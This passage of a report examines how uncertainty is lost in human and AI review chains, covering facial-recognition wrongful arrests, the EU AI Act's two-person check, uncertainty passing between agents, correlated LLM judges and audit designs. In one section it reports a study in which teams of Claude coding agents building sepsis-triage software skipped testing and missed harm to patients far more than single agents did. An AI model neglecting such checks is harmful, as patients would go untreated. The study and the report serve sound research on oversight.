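4. A Fargo detective looked at Lipps's driving licence and social media, and wrote that she appeared to match the suspect's facial features, body type and hairstyle. Nobody from the department contacted her.
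5. County prosecutors applied for an arrest warrant, stating that there was probable cause, and a judge agreed, according to FindLaw.
6. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July 2025.

Lipps spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota. Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months* reports that police didn't interview her properly until 19 December. Her bank records placed her more than 1,200 miles from Fargo at the time of the frauds, and the charges were dropped five days after the interview. FindLaw notes that her attempt to contest the transfer contributed to the delay. In September 2026, TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reported that she was suing Fargo and the detective for $10 million.

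The detective's comparison of the photographs was hardly independent evidence, although Fargo's police chief said that his department had taken further steps "independent of AI". The software had picked Lipps because her face resembled the suspect's, and the detective then confirmed that it did. This is an extreme form of the optimizer's curse. Clearview holds more than 60 billion images, so its best match will usually look convincing even if the culprit isn't among them. If one person in a million looks enough like a suspect to persuade a detective, a database covering 100 million people would include about 100 such people, at most one of whom would be the culprit.

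The prosecutor and the judge added two more approvals, but no published account describes either of them checking her identity separately. Someone who counted each approval as separate evidence would have greatly overestimated the strength of the evidence.

A rule that matches are only leads doesn't prevent this if officers can ignore it. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that police in Florence, Kentucky, had such a rule when a detective had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man*, in the newsletter Uniting Now (2026), reports that the software had returned two different men, so at least one match had to be wrong. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge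 let his lawsuit against the detective proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### What counts as corroboration

Showing a witness a set of photographs is a more promising check, but the software can spoil it. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* describes cases in which police put a facial-recognition match among photographs of people who looked less like the suspect, so witnesses chose the match. The ACLU attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to this. In other cases, the only check was an officer's comparison of the images.

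Suppose software matches a suspect who has a 20% chance of being the culprit, and a witness picks a real culprit out of six photographs 80% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect only one time in six, being picked raises the probability to 55%. But if the software has found someone who looks so much like the culprit that the witness would pick them 60% of the time even if they were innocent, the probability rises only to 25%. An investigator who uses the first calculation in the second situation will be badly overconfident.

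Such a check can still protect the officer in court. Detroit police included Porcha Woodruff's photograph in a lineup and wrongly arrested her for carjacking. A judge dismissed her lawsuit because her lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause (Michigan Public, 2025).

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) also counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. These cases show how the failures happen but not how often, because nobody has published a matching count of all searches and arrests. Many errors may also remain unknown, since not everyone has bank records that show where they were on the day in question.

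### When people have to answer for their judgments

Organisations often name the person who signs off to make that person more careful. Psychological research suggests this works only under certain conditions. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, had people read someone's answers to a personality test and predict that person's other answers. People who knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate and more appropriately confident. Those who learned this only after reading the answers did not show the same improvement.

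*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed many such experiments. People thought most critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to a well-informed audience that cared about accuracy and sound reasoning and whose views they didn't know. People who knew the audience's views tended to move towards them. People who had already committed to a position tended to look for ways to defend it.

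An approver in a review chain usually sees the model's answer and a supervisor's recommendation before forming their own judgment, so the easiest judgment to defend is the one already in front of them. Still, accountability can reduce undue reliance on machines. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports flight-simulator experiments in which students who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from trusting an automated aid.

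Unequal blame can also make people too cautious. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, and the organisation penalises the squared error but counts it double when the event doesn't happen. The forecaster then expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − p)² + 2 × 0.3p² for stating a probability p, which is smallest at p = 0.7/1.3, or about 54%. Mandel and Barnes gave a similar explanation for the Canadian analysts' caution, but they had no comparison group without accountability.

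Reviewers can also avoid blame by escalating. A reviewer who may be punished for clearing a bad case, but never for escalating a good one, has an incentive to escalate every case they aren't certain is good. The next reviewer then gets more cases, a smaller share of which are real problems, so escalation becomes weaker evidence that a case is bad.

### Requiring two people to check

When an AI system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, the EU's AI Act forbids anyone to act on the identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it (Article 14(5), as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*). This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus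 enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 200 are correct, and each checker confirms 90% of the correct matches and 10% of the false ones:

| Checks | Correct matches confirmed | False matches confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
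| One person | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Two people with unrelated errors | 162 | 8 | 95% |
| Two people who always agree | 180 | 80 | 69% |

Two people who compare the same pair of photographs are likely to be closer to the last row than they would hope, because a face similar enough to fool one of them may well fool the other. The word "separately" should stop the second person from just countersigning, but the article doesn't require that person to work without knowing the first one's verdict, or to use any evidence besides the images. Having one of them check where the identified person was at the time would probably help more than a second look at the face.

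Existing studies test the rule only indirectly. The pairs in Warren and colleagues' study removed most of the AI's false flags, but they decided together, and the study had no single arbiter for comparison. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that two-person crews in simulated flights were just as likely as individuals to follow a faulty automated aid. Those crews also worked together, so separate checks might do better.

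The rule in Article 14(5) would have required more than the reported check in the Lipps case, where one detective compared the images. However, the article also allows EU or national law to waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The exemption could therefore cover arrests like those in the American cases, where people went to jail because of a false match.

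## What changes when the reviewers are themselves models?

When models review one another's work, uncertainty can be lost even if no one deletes a hedge, because much of what they exchange consists of search queries, database fields and approvals, which usually have no place for a probability. Researchers have developed ways to pass uncertainty on, but have tested them mostly on small models. Adding model reviewers also gives less assurance than one might expect from their number, because they tend to make the same mistakes, and in some experiments teams of agents checked their work less than a single agent did.

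### What a handoff between agents leaves out

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, often using tools such as web search. Each step has to produce something definite for the next one to use. For example, the agent has to give a search engine one query, even if it was unsure which of several was best.

In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that chooses among three queries. It might assign them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, or of 36%, 34% and 30%. It sends the same query in both cases, so anyone who sees only the query can't tell a confident choice from a near-tie. They use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where later steps rely on an uncertain decision because it arrives in a clean, usable form.

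The loss can be large. If the two cases are equally common and the agent's probabilities are calibrated, it sends the right query 65.5% of the time. A later agent that always forecast this average would be calibrated, but its forecast would always be 29.5 points away from the real frequency for that kind of case. This adds 0.087 to the Brier score, about 12 times as much as grouping 62% and 79% under "likely". An agent that assumed every query was right would add another 0.119.

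When a summariser drops a hedge, someone can compare the summary with its source. But an agent's doubt about a query may have existed only in the model's internal calculations, in which case there is no record to compare the agent's output with.

A handoff can also conceal an ambiguity. In another of the paper's examples, an agent has to find out where the composer of the soundtrack to *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, but the agent reports only that Hans Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, so the next agent has no sign that the question was ambiguous.

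### Is one number enough?

Shi and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, attaching a probability to each decision, is not enough, because a single number can show that a decision is risky without showing why. The reason matters because the next agent should ask the user what they meant if the question is ambiguous, but search again if the search found little. They propose passing on part of the model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally before it produces any words.

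To test this, they had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, use web search to answer questions that required several facts. They ran each question 20 times and counted it as uncertain if the answers varied a lot in meaning. A separate program then used what the model had passed on to predict which questions were uncertain. The table shows the program's AUROC, which is how often it ranked an uncertain question above a stable one in random pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

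| What the model passed on | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 62% |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 67% |
| The answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 79% |
| The answer and part of the hidden state | 87% |

The test shows only that the score the researchers passed on was a poor one, not that one number is too little. They had defined uncertainty by a single number, how much the 20 answers varied, and passing on that number would have ranked every pair correctly. The test also measures how stable the answers were, not how accurate, since a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times.

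In another comparison in the paper, giving the downstream model an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every model tested. This is evidence for passing on some information about uncertainty, but a less confident model isn't always better calibrated.

Readable scores have large practical advantages, because anyone with a record of outcomes can recalibrate them. An auditor can't read a hidden state, and a company that pays to use a closed model usually can't access the model's hidden state at all. Shi and colleagues accept that scores are useful for simple risks, and recommend adding a readable summary to the hidden state when people need to inspect it.

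Their best argument is that the next agent needs to know the reason for the doubt, but an agent could convey that without hidden states too. It could pass on "36%, with the second choice at 34%, because the question is ambiguous", which people can read and check.

### Following uncertainty through a system

*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a survey by Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), sorts the ways of passing on uncertainty by who or what uses it: a model while answering a single request, other parts of the software when deciding what to do next, or people and organisations.

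One of the survey's examples is an assistant that answers questions about company policy. An employee asks whether they can approve a laptop purchase for a contractor, but the policies the assistant finds hardly mention contractors. While drafting an answer, the model has some internal measure of confidence. The software can turn this into a score and use it to decide whether to involve a human reviewer. The employee might then see a warning, and an auditor might later read the score, but only if the software logged it.

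The use of a score can also change as it passes through the layers of review. A score that ranks drafts well enough to help a reviewer choose which to read first may be too inaccurate for deciding which drafts the system can send without review. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend tracking what a score refers to and what decision it is guiding, as well as its value.

Two recent methods try to carry uncertainty between the parts of a system. The first estimates how likely an agent is to be wrong, given what it received from others. An older method, PropUQ-MAS, assumes that a riskier message can never make the agent that receives it less likely to be wrong. But the receiving agent might reject a wrong answer, or replace a right one with a mistake. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, allow for both with this formula:

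**log-odds that the receiver is wrong = b + (1 − r) × d₀ + r × d₁**

Here b reflects signals from the receiver alone, such as its stated uncertainty, and r is the estimated chance that the sender is wrong. A trained model reads both agents' messages and estimates two adjustments, d₀ for when the sender is right and d₁ for when it is wrong.

Suppose the receiver's own signals suggest a 20% chance of error, so b is −1.39. If the receiver copied the sender's answer, the adjustments might be −0.5 and 1.5. Its risk of error would then be 22% if the sender had a 30% chance of being wrong, and 43% if the sender had an 80% chance. If the receiver rejected the sender's answer, the adjustments might be 1.5 and −0.5, and its risk would be 38% with the first sender and 18% with the second.

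The researchers tested PropUQ-MAS on teams of four agents built from small Qwen3 models. It ranked about five more pairs in every 100 correctly than a version that read only the final agent's output. When the agents worked in a line, using risk estimates carried forward from earlier agents raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 63.1% to 65.5%. These gains are modest, and with the largest model, PropUQ-MAS did better in half of the 18 comparisons on maths and medical questions. The method works only after the receiver has answered. The researchers tested how well it ranks risks, but not whether its probabilities are calibrated.

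The second method revises inherited uncertainty when new evidence arrives. In *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent passes on a list of possible answers, each with a probability and some hidden-state information. A trained program then adjusts the probabilities to fit the new evidence. For example, an agent might pass on answers A, B and C at 50%, 30% and 20%. If new evidence multiplies their weights by 0.4, 2 and 1, they become 20%, 60% and 20%, making B the most likely answer. An agent that had received only "A, 50%" could have become less sure of A but wouldn't have known to switch to B.

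The researchers compared LProp with four other methods on four sets of questions, using two small models. LProp was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones in all eight tests, and it processed 61% and 71% less text than the two rivals the paper highlights for that comparison. The improvement in answers varied. With Qwen3-8B, LProp scored 83% on one set of yes-or-no questions, against 79% for the best rival, but on maths questions the difference was only 0.3 points.

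Passing on only the probabilities, or a short written summary, recovered fewer errors than the full method, so the hidden states contained useful information that the readable versions left out. But LProp needs access to those states, and one model generally can't use another's, so it wouldn't help a chain that combines models from different companies.

### Passing on evidence nobody has understood yet

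All these methods pass on doubts that an agent already has. An agent may also discard evidence because it doesn't yet understand why the evidence matters. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text-based games whose rules the agents had to discover. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight agents each played once and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next.

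All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience. Agents that received the full record did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm in itself. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. In the games with the largest losses, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss when their writers could also read the full record of earlier games.

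Telling the writers to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open made little difference. An agent can only list open questions it has thought of, so asking it to list uncertainties can't replace keeping the original evidence.

### How confident are model reviewers?

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) reports that models that read more became more confident but hardly more accurate. The models, all now old, scored scientific papers out of ten and stated their confidence. The researchers compared these scores with human reviewers' scores, using a collection of about 28,000 papers.

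When five models saw only the title, keywords and abstract, their stated confidence mostly ranged from 50% to 100%. With the full text, it rose to between 70% and 100%. But the average gap between their scores and human scores shrank by only 0.1 to 0.4 points in four models and grew by 0.5 points in the fifth. Four other models, built to reason at length before answering, were just as confident with the full text and no more consistently accurate.

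The models usually scored papers too high. On papers that people had given three points or less, the average gap between the models' scores and people's was 4.5 to 6.2 points. On papers that people had given seven or more, it was about one point or less. The models gave high scores to almost everything, so they looked accurate on good papers, but their approval was weak evidence that a paper was good.

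Human scores are an imperfect measure of a paper's quality, though. Reviewers typically differ from one another by 1 to 1.5 points, and one model's scores correlated slightly more strongly with citations after five years (0.21) than the human scores did (0.14). The models also rated the idea when they saw the abstract but the whole paper when they saw the full text, so the two tests differed in more than the amount of text. A stated confidence of 90% in a score isn't the probability of any defined event, so the study can't measure calibration in the strict sense.

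Akella and colleagues easily reduced some of the inflation by adding scoring guidance to the prompt and letting two of the models reason for longer. The average gap fell from 1.9 points to 1.1 for one model and from 2.8 to 1.8 for the other.

### When several models agree

Organisations often ask several models to judge the same answer. As with human reviewers, agreement is worth less if the models make the same mistakes. Researchers summarise this with an effective number of judges:

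**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten independent judges if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but as only one if they always make the same errors (ρ = 1).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions.

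A majority vote of the model judges was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge was more accurate than the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But an organisation needs questions with known answers to identify the best judge, and the best model differed from set to set.

Newer models are more accurate but may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels:

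| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

With these figures, when two of the frontier judges agree, they are right about 95% of the time. If their errors were independent, as multiplying their odds assumes, they would be right more than 99% of the time.

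Errors were about as correlated between companies as among Google's own models, so choosing models from different companies didn't make the judges much more independent. Mixing strong and weak models raised the effective number of judges, but the mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than the three frontier models. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%). The effective number measures only how much the judges repeat one another, so the panel's accuracy has to be checked separately.

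Mistakes in the labels could explain some of the correlation. Suppose three judges are each right 96% of the time and make independent errors, but 4% of the labels used to mark them are wrong. When a label is wrong, the judges will usually appear to make the same error. Their measured accuracy would be 92% and their measured correlation 0.46, close to the figures for the three frontier models. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the labels hardly changed the correlation among their open models. But those models make many more errors of their own, so wrong labels would affect their figures much less.

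*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and "decision models", a cheaper kind of automated judge. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data can't separate them. Until someone separates these causes, organisations can't assume that a different kind of model will provide an independent check.

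### When every agent has only part of the job

Agents that divide a task can also skip checks that a single agent would have made. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming task to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight coders. The agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

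With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most about 5 for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So testing one agent, or a team on another task, is a poor way to predict how a team will behave.

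The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when others could also act. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. On average across the models, single agents' software caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams' software did. Adjusting statistically for the three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. The adjustment can't prove that the missing checks caused the gap, and the model reading the transcripts knew how each run had ended. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models.

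As with layered judgments, checking each step separately isn't enough. Eight coders may each correctly report that their own module works, but none of the reports shows whether the whole system is safe.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some of the more capable models on the sepsis task, but not consistently.

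Teams did best when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and also made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished system, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, the two changes together raised the share of cases caught by an average of 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Appointing the coder alone raised it by 26 points, and the document alone by 15. Catching more cases also meant spending more, which conflicted with the team's other goal, so these figures reflect caution as well as competence. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and teams built from other models might respond differently.

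The document hardly changed how often agents tested the software or noticed harm, and seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious. Appointing a safety lead, by contrast, brought testing, discovery and repair back to about the level of a single agent, probably because one agent again had both the duty to check the whole system and the authority to fix it.

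## Which review designs keep uncertainty honest?

The most useful design is probably a record of the model's original probability, who changed it and why, because most of the other designs depend on such a record. Telling models to preserve certainty and printing a range beside each probability word also help, but neither keeps the original figure.

The evidence for these designs is weaker than the evidence for the faults they address. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a chain of human reviewers adopted one of them and the decision-maker received better calibrated probabilities as a result. A few tests come close, and the rest of the case comes from single steps, past failures or mathematics:

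| Design | Fault it addresses | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A record that travels with the judgment | Lost probabilities, sources and reasons | Chains of AI agents, but not for probabilities |
| First estimates made before seeing the model's | Copying the model and counting its evidence twice | One human step |
| Scoring every layer | Steps that add error | Real business chains, for sales forecasts |
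| Recalibration at the end | Consistent over- or underconfidence | Past forecasts from a real human chain |
| Random audits of cleared cases | Errors that nobody escalated | Sampling theory and medical follow-up |
| Visible dissent | Majority views that hide disagreement | Case histories |
| Proper scoring rules for reviewers | Rewards for boldness or caution | Mathematical proof and one human step |

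### A record that travels with the judgment

The record holds the model's original probability, its sources, and every later change with its author and reason. Software copies these fields from step to step, and no model or editor can rewrite them. If the judgment depends on earlier assessments, the record includes their probabilities too. Otherwise a conclusion that needs three premises, each 80% likely, can reach the approver marked 80% likely.

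Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a supplier will miss a delivery date, and three people review the judgment. The company can avert a loss of 100 by paying 85 for a backup supplier, which makes sense only if the risk is above 85%. Without a record, the approver reads "very likely (90%)" and pays. With one, the approver also sees this:

| Who | Probability | Reason given | New evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
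| Model | 70% | The supplier's past deliveries and current port delays | – |
| Analyst | 80% | The supplier said by phone that a machine had broken down | Yes |
| Logistics officer | 87% | Port delays | No |
| Supervisor | 90% | "Safer to plan for a late delivery" | No |

Only the phone call added evidence. The logistics officer counted the port delays a second time, and the supervisor was making a plan rather than a forecast. The approver should still ask them both before discarding either change, because the logistics officer may know that the model usually underestimates port delays. If neither has anything to add, the best available figure is the analyst's 80%, and the backup isn't worth buying.

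The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave their own evidence 1.6 times its proper weight. If this analyst's past scores show the same overweighting, dividing the change in log-odds by 1.6 refines the probability to 77%.

The best test of such a record in a chain is Liu's experiment with text-based games. Agents that received the full record of earlier games learned as much as a single agent that had played them all, while agents that received short notes learned less. But the agents were passing on game rules, not probabilities. In one of the mammogram studies, reviewers corrected more errors when they knew whether an AI or a radiologist had made the marks, which supports recording the source.

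British intelligence analysts already provide part of such a record. Under UK government guidance, they give a confidence rating with a statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgment and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

The main objection is that busy approvers won't read the record, or will misuse it. An approver who averaged the four figures would get 82% and count the model's evidence four times. Showing one current figure, with the changes underneath, should reduce that risk. Agencies also can't reveal every source to every reader, so some of their records will have gaps.

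### First estimates made before seeing the model's

People who see a model's estimate first may copy it, and later reviewers may mistake the copies for independent support. To prevent this, each reviewer can write down their own estimate and reasons before the software reveals the model's.

Recording the reviewer's estimate before they see the model's also makes it easier to combine the two judgments. Suppose a case starts at even odds and the model gives 80%. A reviewer with separate evidence writes 60% before seeing the model's figure and 75% afterwards. Multiplying the odds for 80% and 60% gives 86%. Someone who had only the reviewer's later figure might combine 80% with 75% and get 92%, which counts the model's evidence twice.

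In the experiment with trainee teachers, people who judged before seeing the AI's advice resisted misleading advice about as well as people without AI. However, a reviewer who judges first may still make the same mistake as the model if both read the same file, because their evidence isn't independent.

Lerner and Tetlock's review found that people tend to defend positions they have already taken, so asking reviewers to commit to an estimate can also backfire. It may be better to combine the reviewer's first estimate with the model's, using a formula fitted to past cases, than to ask the reviewer to reconsider.

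First estimates take time, and many organisations adopt AI to save time. Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay in the CIA's journal, that digital platforms that reward speed gradually make it harder for analysts to sustain deep understanding and restraint. If a first estimate takes 30 minutes and checking the model's takes 10, a team with 300 cases a week needs 100 extra hours a week. Asking for first estimates in a random tenth of cases would take only 10 extra hours, and the team could still learn whether reviewers add information that the model's estimates lack.

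The team could instead ask for first estimates only when the model is unsure, since the fact-checkers' own research helped most in those cases. But reviewers would soon learn that a request for an estimate means the model is near 50%. To hide this, the software should also request estimates for some cases where the model is confident.

### Scoring every layer

Forecast value added can identify reviewers who make forecasts worse. Companies have used it in real sales forecasting chains, so scoring has been tested more than the other designs. However, most published records cover only one human step.

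Removing a layer that adds error isn't always safe. An analyst may work carefully only because a supervisor checks the result, and scores collected while the supervisor was there don't measure how the analyst would work alone. A company could test this by choosing half the cases at random, telling the analyst in advance that nobody will check them, and comparing the final scores for the two halves. It should also look at the decisions, since merchants at the spare-parts chain raised its profits by overriding an algorithm's forecasts.

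Scoring requires many outcomes. If a supervisor adds ten percentage points to every calibrated forecast, the Brier score rises by 0.01. A company with forecasts like those in the earlier delivery example would need nearly 700 deliveries before that difference reached three standard errors, enough to rule out chance with some confidence. An intelligence office with 50 clear outcomes a year would need almost 14 years, which is probably longer than the supervisor would stay.

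When outcomes take a long time to arrive, reviewers can also make forecasts that can be checked sooner. An office that predicts whether a country will go to war within five years could also predict whether that country will call up reservists within three months. Scores on the short-term questions give an early warning of overconfidence, but a reviewer who is calibrated over three months may not be calibrated over five years.

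For questions that will never have a clear answer, an organisation can only check how people reached their judgments. In February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 reports, which the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected after reviewing hundreds from the past decade. The CIA cited poor tradecraft and a lack of political independence, rather than forecasts that had proved wrong. Such a review depends on the reviewers' standards and possible biases. Scoring the reports' forecasts would have checked their accuracy more objectively.

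### Recalibrating the final probability

If a chain consistently makes people too confident or too cautious, a rule fitted to past outcomes can correct the final figure. Mandel and Barnes came closest to testing this on a human chain when they corrected the Canadian intelligence forecasts. Their correction worked well on the forecasts they had fitted it to, but they calculated it years afterwards, so no decision-maker used the corrected figures.

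Recalibration fails when the staff change. Suppose a cautious supervisor always halves the log-odds, which turns a well-founded 80% into 67%. The company learns to correct this by doubling the log-odds it receives. A new supervisor then passes on 80% unchanged, and the correction turns it into 94%. The outdated correction adds 0.020 to the Brier score, slightly more than the 0.018 the old supervisor's caution would have added uncorrected.

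If outcomes arrive quickly, the company can soon notice the problem. Of the next 50 cases marked 94%, it would expect 47 to happen, but only about 40 will, a shortfall that is very unlikely to be chance. If outcomes take five years, the company will use the wrong correction for at least that long.

A rule can also worsen calibration when the cases change. Dai and colleagues tested a standard rule that had been fitted to questions from two forecasting sites. When they applied it to a third site, one model's calibration got worse. Reviewers may respond to the rule itself. Someone who learns that the software doubles their log-odds may start halving them before reporting them.

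With a full record, the company can fit a separate correction for each reviewer, so one person's departure doesn't invalidate the other corrections. Each correction is then based on fewer past cases, and when there are few, it is safer to apply only part of the estimated correction.

### Auditing cases that nobody escalated

Organisations often investigate the cases they escalate but never learn what happened to the ones they cleared. They then don't know how many errors the first reviewer missed, and a recalibration rule fitted to the escalated cases will be wrong for the cleared ones. Investigating a random sample of the cleared cases addresses both problems.

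In the earlier escalation example, a reviewer cleared 610 answers marked 90%, of which 10 were wrong, and escalated 390, of which 90 were wrong. If the company audits a random tenth of the cleared answers, it checks 61, of which one will be wrong on average. Each audited answer represents ten, so the company would estimate 10 errors among the cleared answers. Adding the 90 known errors among the escalated answers gives an estimated 100 errors in 1,000, which matches the model's 90% overall.

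An audit this small could easily find no errors, and the error rate among cleared answers could still be almost 5%, or about 30 errors. In a large set of cases, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% requires auditing about 300 answers and finding no errors. The main objection to random audits is this workload, most of which goes into confirming answers that were right.

Auditors can do fewer checks overall by sampling doubtful cases at a higher rate than the rest, as long as every case has some chance of selection. If they check half of the answers near the escalation threshold and a tenth of the others, they count each error they find as two in the first group and as ten in the second to estimate the total.

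Sampling theory guarantees that this works in any chain, provided the auditors can find out the truth. But an auditor who reads the same file as the first reviewer may repeat the first reviewer's mistake. Breast screening researchers avoid this by following up women who weren't called back for more tests. Without that follow-up, Warren and colleagues couldn't have known that pairs of readers had dismissed the AI's correct flags on 93 women.

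### Keeping dissent visible to the approver

Three reviewers who estimate 80%, 80% and 20% have the same average as three who all estimate 60%. An approver who sees only the average has no reason to ask about the disagreement, although the reviewer who said 20% may know something important, such as that the goods have already left the port. The approver should therefore see the average, the separate estimates and the dissenter's reason.

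The evidence for this comes mostly from cases such as the Iraq estimate, where the phrase "most agencies believe" hid how divided the specialists were. But people remember dissent mainly when it turns out to be right. The US Department of Energy correctly doubted that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, yet it wrongly agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Scoring dissenting estimates alongside the others would show how much weight each dissenter deserves.

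Visible dissent also lets an approver choose whichever estimate suits them. Agreeing in advance on a rule for combining the estimates makes this harder. Approvers could still depart from the combined figure, but they would have to record their own probability and their reason.

Reviewers may be afraid to dissent. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that American intelligence staff are learning to stay silent because of firings and the loss of security clearances. A report with no recorded dissent would then look more reliable than it is. If reviewers write their first estimates separately, they can reveal disagreement without having to challenge a colleague. Leaving out their names would offer some protection, though in a small office people may still recognise who wrote what.

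### Rewarding reviewers for honest probabilities

Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, reviewers get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, but some rules that look reasonable reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty is the absolute gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and a reviewer believes that an event is 70% likely. Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while stating 100% gives only 0.30. Squaring the gap, as the Brier score does, removes this incentive to exaggerate.

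In a chain, the organisation can reward each reviewer for improving the figure they received. Let m be that figure, r the reviewer's own figure, and y the outcome (1 or 0):

**reward = (m − y)² − (r − y)²**

Suppose a reviewer's score is the Brier score of the original estimate minus the Brier score of the revised one. The reviewer can't change the original's score, so the best strategy is still to report an honest belief. A reviewer who has good evidence for raising a 70% estimate to 80% expects to gain 0.01. One who raises a calibrated 70% to 80% without evidence expects to lose 0.01, and one who changes nothing gets zero. This removes the incentive to make small changes just to look busy.

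It also prevents two reviewers from gaining by agreeing that the first will submit a bad figure so that the second can earn a reward for correcting it. When their rewards are added together, the first reviewer's figure cancels out, so the total depends only on the figure the first reviewer received and the one the second passed on.

Other ways of gaming the score remain:

- Reviewers who can choose their cases may pick those where the incoming figure is obviously wrong. Assigning cases at random prevents this.
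- A prize for the best score encourages gambling. If ten reviewers all believe an event is 70% likely and report this honestly, each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. If one of them states 100% instead, that person wins 70% of the time.
- A reviewer with influence over the outcome can make a forecast come true, for instance by delaying an order.

Even a well-designed reward may be too weak to make people report what they believe. Someone who believes 80% and states 85% expects to lose only 0.0025 points, which matters little compared with the risk of blame for a bad decision. Rewards also can't make people aware of their errors. The fact-checkers earned more for accurate answers, yet still gave overconfident probabilities. Rewarding agreement with senior reviewers, which an organisation may be tempted to do when the outcome takes years, would pay people to conform.

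### The Alan Turing Institute's study

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of how to present AI's uncertainty to senior officials. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, carried it out for the British government's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its intelligence agency GCHQ. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed earlier work and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials made decisions about election security using results from a fictional AI classifier.

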